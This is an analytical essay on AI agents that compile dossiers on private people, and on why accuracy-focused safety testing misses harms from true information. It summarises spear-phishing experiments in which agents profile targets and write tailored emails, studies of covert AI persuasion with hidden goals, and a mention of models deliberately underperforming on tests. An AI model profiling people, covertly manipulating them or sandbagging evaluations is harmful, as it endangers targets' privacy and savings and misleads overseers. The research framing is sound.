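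The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas worried about such models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

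The courts disagreed about why the Department acted. Katsas concluded it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same court had also attributed the designation to that refusal. Lin thought a refusal alone would not have led to such a severe punishment, since the Department had accepted the same restrictions for two years. Her evidence on timing is strong, but the refusal and the criticism came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

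On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. A rehearing would not settle whether the surveillance is lawful either.

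#### Who should set the limit

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument has considerable merit, because voters can't remove Amodei and a company may later allow a use it now forbids. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* notes, for example, that in February 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to apply its technology to weapons or surveillance.

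But this argument supports legislation more than it supports the Department's clause. "All lawful uses" is a meaningful limit only where lawmakers have considered the use, and Congress has not yet decided whether agencies may use AI to combine the records they buy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company is well placed to write the rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw the dispute as more about personalities and politics than policy.

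The dispute also covered only Americans. Carol is English, so neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped the Department from using Claude to compile a file on everyone in her town.

### Tools that compile public data

*This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, by Lacsina, reports that the face-recognition company Clearview AI is testing a prototype called InquiryIQ, which can start from a face, whereas the agents that Paleka, Chen and their colleagues built started from a name. After Clearview's existing system suggests who is in a photograph, InquiryIQ searches the web for that person's aliases, addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts, and organises the results for an investigator.

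An officer with a photograph of 500 people at a demonstration could order a dossier on every recognisable person without knowing any of their names. If each dossier cost $16, dossiers on all 500 would cost about $8,000.

Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and says that it has not released the tool to police and that a person would have to verify the results. It also argues that automating the search could leave a clearer record of how investigators found information. Such a record would be more useful to a defendant or a judge than to a demonstrator whom the police never charge, because she would probably never see it.

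The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology report that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have bought access to a platform that can show all the social media posts from a given area. The platform also displays a person's linked accounts and lists of friends, and estimates people's attitudes from their wording.

Less is known about Britain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the country's intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data. The group thinks they can probably map relationships, predict people's movements and pick out targets. It had to infer this from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches, so its account of what the tools can do is tentative. It is more certain that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many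 of the rules that bind other public bodies.

### What such files could be good for

If Carol did not come home one Tuesday, the police could use the stranger's dossier to work out where to look and to learn that she may have had a seizure. Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit, already helps search for missing people this way. Its volunteers look through public web pages for clues, and it passes what they find to the police.

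This is a strong argument for letting the police use an agent that night, but a weak one for keeping a file on everyone. The police would have a reason to look for Carol in particular, and her brother could tell them most of what they needed to know by phone. Agents also reduce the need for a standing file, because if one can compile a dossier in minutes, there is little to gain from having compiled it years earlier.

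Some crimes are harder to solve without a standing record. The police in Virginia found Chatrie only because Google had stored its users' movements, and searching the web afterwards could not have replaced those records. A defender of privacy can reply that the government does not need all such records if a company holds them and releases a few under a warrant. That arrangement preserves much of the benefit, but Google says it can no longer answer these warrants, and some robbers will probably go free as a result.

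Foreign intelligence is another difficult case. An agency looking for another country's spies doesn't know their names, so it may have to search many people's records for a pattern. In his statement, Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and few critics of mass surveillance would want to end either.

Because the targets are rare, as they were for the employer who searched for secret accounts, a search can flag many more innocent people than targets. If 1,000 spies live in the United States, a method that catches 900 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 other people would flag about 342,000 innocent people, or 380 for every spy it catches. The agency might then investigate them all more closely, though they had done nothing to cause it. A better method would flag fewer innocent people, but the agency would still need everyone else's records to run it.

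## Manipulation with the help of a profile

Someone can also use a file on Carol to influence her. He may want her money, her vote or her silence, and knowing about her epilepsy could help him get any of them. Whether he manipulates her depends on how he uses what he knows.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone manipulates Carol when they deliberately steer her decision, without her noticing, by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. Rational persuasion, which gives her reasons she can examine, and coercion, which leaves her only one sensible option, both happen in the open. Deception is a kind of manipulation on this account, because a person who believes a lie may reason well from a false premise that someone else supplied.

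One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the influence would still work if Carol fully understood it. A good argument or a credible threat would, but a trick usually wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a similar suggestion by the philosopher Alan Strudler.

The encyclopedia also gives the main objection, which is that most people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. That doesn't seem to explain every case, since guilt can work on people who see exactly what is going on. But their account fits the use of profiles well, because someone who has a profile of Carol will usually hide at least how much he knows.

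Nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, but a profile can reveal one person's particular fears and money troubles, and when they feel worst. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used such detection to target advertisements.

### One profile, three uses

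Suppose that everything in the stranger's dossier on Carol is true, and that he sells copies of it.

A company that makes seizure alarms buys a profile of Carol. At five to eight on Tuesdays, just before she cycles home, it shows her an advertisement in which a woman lies beside a bicycle on an empty road. The alarm works and the advertisement contains no false statement. But the company is manipulating Carol, because it chose the picture and the time using what it knew about her fears, and she thinks everyone sees the same advertisement. If the company had instead written to her, explained how it worked out her diagnosis and enclosed the alarm's test results, it would have been trying to persuade her rather than manipulate her, even though she might well be furious and it may have wronged her by working out the diagnosis at all.

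A fraudster buys another copy of Carol's profile and writes to her, posing as the epilepsy clinic. The letter says that she can drive again in June if she first confirms her details on a website. Carol reasons sensibly that the letter is probably genuine, because a stranger wouldn't know about her seizures or the June date.

A blackmailer threatens to tell Carol's employer about her epilepsy unless she pays him £300. He hides only his name. Carol understands what he is doing and may pay anyway, because he has left her with two bad options. Susser and colleagues would call this coercion, although some philosophers define manipulation as a kind of pressure and would count some blackmail as manipulation.

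The advertiser needs to know what persuades Carol, the fraudster needs details that outsiders don't know, and the blackmailer needs only one fact that she would pay to hide. An agent can evidently find such facts, since one uncovered a volunteer's affair. But no ethics board would approve an experiment in blackmail, so the experimental evidence is about appeals and impersonation.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) replied to Susser and colleagues that only testing can show whether manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy. Most experiments since then have measured something simpler, such as whether people change their minds, click on a link or give money.

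### Changing people's opinions

Early results conflicted. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages had more influence than unmatched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages were no more persuasive when a language model tailored them to people's demographic traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed that their result didn't settle whether tailoring works and that better models or methods might make it more effective.

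In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people who had no such facts. The same facts did not measurably help human debaters.

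The researchers also reported that the six facts made GPT-4 more persuasive than it was without them, but that result depended on a calculation error. According to their *Author Correction* (2026), the facts raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49%, with a confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 128% rise, so they may have helped a great deal or not at all. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't show that the data was the reason.

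Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger experiment, which could detect much smaller effects. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In the simplest kind of personalisation, the model was given the participant's level of agreement with a statement and their explanation for it. In more elaborate kinds, the researchers also trained models on nine demographic and political facts about participants.

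Personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped more, adding 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.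 They seem more like a by-product of pushing models to produce more facts.

The quantity of information also seems to explain how AI beats experts at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. If its advantage had come from a deep understanding of each listener, it would presumably have kept some of that advantage in short messages.

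In most of these experiments, people knew that someone was arguing with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. People who already used another AI system could import a summary of their preferences from it, so the chatbot often had some information about its user. For eight weeks, it argued in passing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

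Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure that compares the change with how widely people's views vary. One open conversation moved the views of a different group of participants by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The chatbot rarely found a natural opening to bring up basic income. It never mentioned the topic to 40% of the users it was meant to influence, and those it did reach shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also sensed that something was wrong. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. However, the chatbot only hid its purpose and didn't try to find out what a particular user was afraid of, so the experiment tested only part of what Susser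 and colleagues mean by manipulation.

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, money or health with a model that had a hidden goal. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used such techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. The researchers count an attempt to get round someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails.

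### Getting people to click

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, which used to take a lot of human work.

An early experiment automated spear phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect marketing emails. An agent running on GPT-4o researched each person's projects, interests and colleagues, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The agent's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, and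 56% for AI emails that a person had improved. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same figures.

The experts sent everyone in their group of about 25 the same email, an invitation to join a research project, knowing little more than that the recipients were students or researchers. This email did as well as the ones based on individual profiles, so the result does not show that detailed research makes people click. The agent saved labour, but the extra detail brought no visible gain. With so few people in each group, a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed.

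*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. A program searched the web for each person's email address, read the first five results, wrote a short profile and used it to write an email. Each email cost about three cents. Of the people sent one, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person.

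Personalisation seems to have nearly tripled the click rate, but the groups were different. Everyone who got a personalised email had some information about them online, while most people who got a generic email had no profile. A breakdown by how much the program could find gives a fairer comparison:

| Public information about the recipient | Personalised, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
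|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| No profile | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Personalisation raised the click rate by about two thirds over the generic AI email in the top two rows, but hardly at all for people with a lot of information online. These comparisons are rough because the generic group in each of the first three rows probably had only about 100 people, so one more click would change its rate by about a percentage point.

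The people with the longest profiles clicked least. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased it more and drifted away from the details, which made the emails vaguer. A human researcher with the same kind of information did much better, getting 24 of 99 people to click after five minutes' reading and two minutes' writing per person.

The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a stronger model might well close some of this gap. Even these weak models were cheap enough to be useful to a criminal. At 10%, each click cost about 30 cents, whereas the human researcher needed about half an hour of work per click. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports that the researchers recommend making personal information harder to link online, which would restore some of its obscurity.

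*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) also tested which details make an email convincing. The researchers asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails to them. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's workplace. Others added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, then a colleague and a shared project. Each addition raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of saying "I would click" by 28%, so the odds were about twice as high for the most detailed emails as for the least detailed. The workers knew that every email was fake, so the results show which emails look convincing, not how many people would fall for them.

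Details that were wrong, vague or out of place made the workers suspicious. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) similarly reports that charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one study. A fraudster who wrote to Carol about her diabetes would do worse than one who wrote about a missed parcel.

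### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that "personalised" can mean very different things. Six demographic facts about Carol are also true of many other people, and don't reveal what she worries about when she cycles home. None of these opinion experiments gave a model anything like the 12,800-word dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent wrote, so the small effect of demographic tailoring is weak evidence about what a dossier could do. But the click rates at the university give reason to doubt that more information always makes a message more effective.

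A profile can be very useful to an impostor even when it is nearly useless to a campaigner. Carol's epilepsy, for example, is not evidence for either side of a debate about the voting age. But if a letter that claims to be from an epilepsy clinic mentions her condition, she has strong reason to think the letter is genuine, because few other senders would know about it.

The impostor also needs much less from Carol than someone trying to change her opinion does, because she only has to believe one false thing long enough to type a password. An opinion is tied to many other beliefs and tends to drift back after it changes. In one part of the British experiments, only about 40% of the initial effect remained after a month.

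The number of people who have to respond matters too. An average gain of 0.43 points could come from a large effect on a few people, but an election campaign usually has to sway many to win. For a fraudster who pays three cents an email, one click per ten emails may be plenty. The small effects on opinion are therefore fairly reassuring about elections, except perhaps very close ones, but not about the risk to Carol's savings.

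### The GoLaxy documents

At least one company, GoLaxy of China, appears to have built profiles of real people for political influence. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University studied its internal documents, which the university has since published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record, the company collected social media posts, built psychological profiles from them and used generative AI to write messages tailored to those profiles. According to a Lawfare summary, its "Smart Propaganda System" also gathered millions of data points a day and created false personas.

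The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the documents describe influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. For Taiwan, GoLaxy had charts of government institutions with their political leanings and profiles of more than 5,000 people's accounts, according to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). It also had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and commentators. The essay reports no sign that GoLaxy had used the American profiles in a campaign, since its active work seemed confined to Asia and the Pacific.

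GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that it could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Even if the documents are genuine, they are a company's descriptions of its own products, which companies tend to exaggerate. They are better evidence of what GoLaxy was trying to do than of whether it changed anyone's mind. Judging by the experiments on opinion, fitting messages to each reader's personality probably made them little more persuasive.

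The profiles of American legislators could be more dangerous when used for impersonation or blackmail, which don't require changing a legislator's opinion. Someone who knows a congresswoman's colleagues and current projects can pose as one of those colleagues in a message to her staff, and someone who knows what she has hidden can threaten to publish it.

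## Whether safety work centred on accuracy misses these harms

The fraudster who poses as Carol's epilepsy clinic needs his dossier on her to be right, because one wrong detail could make her suspicious. If someone corrected its mistakes, she would be in more danger. This is awkward for an accuracy-centred approach to AI safety. Someone could argue against that approach as follows:

1. Accuracy-centred safety counts an output as harmful only so far as it is wrong.
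2. A dossier can harm someone even if every line in it is true.
3. That harm tends to grow as more of the lines are true.
4. So an accuracy-centred approach can score a more harmful system as safer.

### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose a company sells dossiers of 100 claims each. Its first agent gets 20% of the claims wrong, and the company sells 1,000 dossiers. Its second agent gets only 3% wrong, about the rate in Paleka and colleagues' experiment, and the company sells 10,000 because customers trust them more.

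| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dossiers sold | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of claims that are false | 20% | 3% |
| False claims | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| True claims | 80,000 | 970,000 |

The second agent's error rate is nearly seven times lower, but it also gives customers twelve times as many true claims about other people.

Someone who counted errors instead of calculating a rate might object to the second agent because false claims had risen by half. That objection depends on how many dossiers the company sells. If it sold 6,000, false claims would fall to 18,000 while true claims rose to 582,000, and the second agent would have both fewer errors and a lower error rate than the first.

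Most of the extra true claims come from the extra dossiers, since the number of true claims per dossier rises only from 80 to 97. That modest gain matters more when a conclusion depends on several facts. If an inference needs five facts and errors fall at random, the first agent gets all five right in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its dossiers, and the second in 0.97⁵, or 86%. The first agent would therefore expose about 330 people and the second about 8,600, which is 26 times as many.

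The example assumes that better accuracy attracts customers. That is plausible, because a dossier is worth less to someone who has to check every line. But sales could also grow because agents get cheaper, even if their accuracy doesn't improve.

### Who judges AI by its errors

Tests for hallucination fit the first premise most closely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one of the company's tests, PersonQA, as a set of questions and "publicly available facts about people". gpt-oss-120b answered 30% of the questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, while an earlier model, o4-mini, answered 36% correctly and 36% incorrectly. If a model declined to answer because a question was intrusive, its accuracy would fall just as if it hadn't known the answer.

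OpenAI ran this test without giving the models web access, and notes that searching the web tends to reduce hallucinations. Web search also lets an agent compile a dossier on a person.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model should admit uncertainty rather than guess. On a test of general knowledge, o4-mini answered almost everything and got 75% of the questions wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got only 26% wrong. OpenAI regards the second result as better, even though the newer model got slightly fewer questions right. A model that followed this advice would leave out Carol's epilepsy if the evidence were thin and state it if the evidence were strong, which is when disclosure would harm her more.

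Accuracy checks also do not penalise extra facts that are correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions telling graders not to count correct details as hallucinations when the reference answer omits them. If someone asked where Carol works, and the model named the library and added that she has epilepsy, a grader following these instructions would not mark the added detail as a hallucination.

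But these are all definitions of hallucination, not of harm. A researcher can use them without believing that only falsehoods cause harm.

European data protection law requires accuracy too, but under the GDPR personal data must also be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of using them. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data* that these two requirements together set a lower and an upper limit on quality. An organisation may not use data that are more precise or detailed than its purpose needs. For example, if Carol's library wants to know whether she can drive its van, it needs to know that she can't until June, but not her diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is correct.

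But the upper limit depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to find out everything about Carol, no true fact about her exceeds what is necessary, so a regulator has to object to the purpose itself.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues offer a more likely defence of the first premise in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that scholars and policymakers pay too little attention to whether AI works. They studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure had reportedly done harm. Michigan's benefits system, for instance, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues thought critics who worried about AI working too well were often repeating the industry's marketing.

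They call functionality a "necessary first step" in protecting people, though, and do not claim that a system is harmless once it works. Their complaint about premature fears also no longer applies in every case. In 2022 it was reasonable to ask whether an agent could write a reliable dossier on a stranger, but Paleka and colleagues have since built an agent that can.

Raji and colleagues also explain why a regulator might be tempted to stop after the first step. When a product works, people have to weigh its harms against its benefits, and they may disagree. A product that doesn't work shouldn't be on sale, and American law on consumer protection, defective products and warranties already covers it. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. These laws are harder to apply to the company with the second agent. Its dossiers do what it promised, so its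 customers have no complaint. Carol could in principle sue over a defective product without having bought it, but she would have trouble pointing to a defect.

Almost nobody, then, seems to believe that the first premise is a complete theory of harm. It describes what certain tests measure, and the argument applies to anyone who thinks a good score on those tests is enough to show that a system is safe.

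### Whether only truths cost people their privacy

Some philosophers think that people lose privacy only when others learn the truth about them. Matheson (2007), in *Unknowableness and Informational Privacy*, holds that a person's informational privacy is other people's ignorance of personal facts about her. Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, adds that privacy comes in degrees. On his account, a person has less privacy the more facts others know about her, the more people know each fact, and the stronger their grounds for believing it.

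This supports the third premise directly. The second agent tells more people more truths about Carol and gives them better grounds for believing it. A customer who reads that she has epilepsy should have some doubt if one in five of the agent's claims is false, but much less if only three in a hundred are. Blaauw gives the example of a compulsive liar who for once passes on a true secret. He thinks the person the secret is about loses some privacy, but perhaps only a little, because the listener has a poor source.

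Don Fallis instead requires a causal connection. In a passage that Blaauw quotes, he says that a person loses privacy about a fact when the fact is causally connected "in an 'appropriate' way" with someone else's believing it. The stranger's inference seems to qualify. Carol's seizures put her on the ward and stopped her driving. Those events led to the two posts, which led to his belief. If an agent had made up a diagnosis of epilepsy for a woman who happened to have it, she would have lost no privacy on this view, although she might be just as alarmed.

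Klemens Kappel also ties privacy to truth, but he separates losing privacy from being wronged. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?* (Schneider, 2025) discusses Kappel's example of a man who breaks into his neighbour's house and reads a letter in German. The man misunderstands it and concludes that the neighbour belongs to a neo-Nazi party. Kappel thinks the neighbour has kept his privacy, because the belief is false, but that the intruder has still violated the neighbour's right to it.

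Schneider thinks that false beliefs can reduce privacy too. She imagines an employer who opens an employee's letter and learns that she has tested positive for Covid. If the test was wrong, it seems odd to say that the employer only attempted to invade her privacy. Schneider compares this to discrimination, which can occur even if the discriminator is wrong about the victim's religion. She suggests that a false belief can reduce someone's privacy if the believer has good grounds for it. Le Morvan (2015), in *Privacy, Secrecy, Fact, and Falsehood*, also argues that privacy covers falsehoods, but Schneider finds his version too broad, because it implies that she would reduce her colleagues' privacy merely by wondering whether any of them were ill.

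False dossiers harm people. Suppose Carol can't drive because she has epilepsy, but an agent concludes that a court banned her for drink-driving. If her employer confronts her with this, she may have to tell him about her epilepsy to keep her job. Schneider credits Carissa Véliz with a similar point, that a false rumour can push its victim into revealing something true.

But none of this contradicts the second premise, that true claims can harm people, because that premise allows that false ones can too. Schneider's view may even strengthen the third premise. If a false claim reduces Carol's privacy when its reader has good grounds for believing it, each mistake the second agent still makes does more damage than one by the first, because readers have more reason to trust the second agent.

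The third premise has exceptions. A landlord who screens Carol will usually treat her better if he has the right Carol Yates. People who want to harass someone at home may go to a wrong address as readily as the right one, and frighten another family. Many true claims, such as Carol's race time, hurt nobody. The premise is most convincing when the user wants something that Carol would refuse him and needs facts to get it. The conclusion is that an accuracy-centred approach *can* get the order wrong, which requires only that such cases exist.

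Schneider's comparison of privacy with defamation suggests why safety work centred on accuracy misses these harms. Searching for evidence counts in favour of someone accused of defamation, where the fault is usually too little checking, but against someone accused of invading privacy, where the fault is too much. When an AI agent confirms each claim about a person from several sources, the extra checking therefore makes it less likely to defame them but more intrusive.

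### The dispute over facial recognition

Critics of facial recognition have made both kinds of objection. One is that it makes mistakes. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, for example, because of a false match. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. Amazon answered that police should accept only matches with a confidence of 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues note that Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

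Two months before that test, the ACLU and other groups had asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments because they feared that police would use it to track protesters and immigrants. A higher threshold is a reasonable response to the test, but it doesn't address that fear, since fewer false matches would make it easier for police to follow a protester.

Making errors equal between groups also misses these harms. Raji and colleagues point out that facial recognition fails on the faces of darker-skinned women. Fixing this would save some of them from a false arrest, but it would also make all of them easier to track.

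New York's transport authority ran a pilot of cameras meant to identify people, with a reported error rate of 100%. If the cameras never identified anyone correctly, they wasted public money and perhaps endangered anyone they misidentified. But they could not have given the authority a record of where people went, so someone worried mainly about surveillance could sensibly prefer them to cameras that worked.

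Each objection has a practical weakness. Raji and colleagues value arguments about failure partly because they are hard to deny. A company would find it harder to dispute 28 false matches than the claim that surveillance is oppressive. However, a critic who relies only on the false matches will have no argument left once the company corrects them. The objection to surveillance will still apply, but it will persuade only people who already care about being watched.

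### A satire about fair treatment

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), in *A Mulching Proposal*, take the objection to its limit. Their satirical paper audits an invented company that turns elderly people into food. An algorithm picks out people who are over 60 and have few friends, and drones collect them. The audit finds that the algorithm is unfair, because it selects white men far more often than anyone else. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, concentrating on the groups it had overlooked, and run it again:

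| Group | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| White transgender women | 3.2% | 46.3% |
| Average of all 30 groups | 9% | 50% |

The gap between the most and least selected groups shrinks from 44 percentage points to 16. The algorithm is now much fairer by this measure, although the share of people it selects has not fallen in any group and has risen sharply in nearly all of them.

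The company also lets people appeal. A drone tells each person that the algorithm has selected her and gives her ten seconds to say whether she thinks it made a mistake. She can argue that she is younger than the algorithm estimated, or has more friends, but not that nobody should be eaten. Carol would be in a similar position if her only right were to correct her dossier. She could report a wrong street but could not object to the diagnosis, because it is true.

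Keyes and colleagues say openly near the end that treating the algorithm's problems as faults of implementation ignores whether killing old people is wrong in principle. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the joke for language models. It proposes a "pluralistically-aligned" model that can adapt to each society's values about whom to mulch, since some might choose the elderly and others immigrants. The engineers have moved from correcting errors to respecting people's preferences, but they still haven't asked whether anyone should be mulched.

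The satire works because its readers already agree that the company should not exist. Readers are more divided over dossiers, which can help police find a missing person or a journalist expose a corrupt minister. A more accurate agent is usually better for those uses. Keyes and colleagues therefore make a good case that a system can improve on every measure in an audit while doing more harm, but not that any particular dossier is harmful.

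### Unreliable weapons and capable surveillance

Amodei raises both objections in the statement he published during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on research to make such systems more reliable.

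He makes no such offer about mass domestic surveillance, and it would make little sense if he did, because he is worried about surveillance AI that works well. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would weaken his objection to the weapons but strengthen his objection to the surveillance. Someone who looked only at the model's error rate would see the same improvement in both cases.

The contrast is imperfect because Amodei also says that autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which a better model would not provide by itself. Errors also matter in surveillance, where an agency could mistake innocent people for spies. But his main reason for refusing surveillance would still stand even if it made no errors.

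### What work on misuse can catch

A defender of current safety work can reply that it has always covered more than errors. Developers also try to stop people from using their models to hurt others, and helping a stalker find someone is clearly misuse, whether or not the address is right. Before releasing deep research, OpenAI worked on strengthening its protections for personal information available online. Models also sometimes refuse to investigate a person, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, even when their findings would probably be accurate. Raji and colleagues even complained that the imbalance ran the other way. Citing a review of AI ethics guidelines, they wrote that the guidelines on preventing harm focused mainly on malicious use of AI that works, and that few addressed the possibility that it might not work.

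This reply refutes the broad claim that safety work cannot detect aggregation harm. An evaluator who asks what a user intends to do with Carol's dossier can find it dangerous without finding any mistakes in it. A narrower claim still holds. Accuracy tests cannot detect this harm, so a developer that improves its scores on them has not shown that it has reduced the harm.

Looking for misuse also misses some cases. It works best when there is an obvious misuser, but someone who asks an agent to look up Carol may only be curious about a new colleague, and learn of her epilepsy without having asked about it. There is also no obvious misuser when an agent has saved a file on everyone in a town and nobody has opened it yet. A developer that checks each search separately may correctly find nothing wrong with any of them, just as neither coin in the earlier example reveals anything alone.

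The two kinds of safety work can also conflict. If a developer lets a model search the web, the model will probably hallucinate less and the developer can publish a better score, but the model will also get better at finding out about private people. Unless someone measures that too, the change will look like a pure gain in safety. The developer can avoid this without giving up accuracy. It could train a model to answer questions about a senator's voting record correctly and to decline to profile a librarian, but a test would have to count that refusal as a success.

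The researcher Monperrus built a hallucination test from his own biography and ran it on dozens of language models. He chose himself because he could be certain of the right answers. A high score means that a model knows a lot about him, which he evidently doesn't mind. If someone built the same test from Carol's life without asking her, a high score would mean that the model could expose her. The evaluator would calculate both scores the same way, and could tell which one signalled a risk only by asking whose life the test covered and whether that person had agreed.

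## What developers' rules, tests and safeguards cover

A developer can measure a risky ability before it releases a model, and add protections or delay the release if the result is too high. It can also release the model but forbid certain uses. The leading AI companies measure how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They forbid some uses of their models against people like Carol, but their safety frameworks don't require them to measure how well a model could compile her dossier.

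### Risks that developers measure before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of AI ability that the company tracks because they could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists several others that OpenAI researches, such as whether a model could copy itself or deliberately underperform in tests, but neither list includes profiling people.

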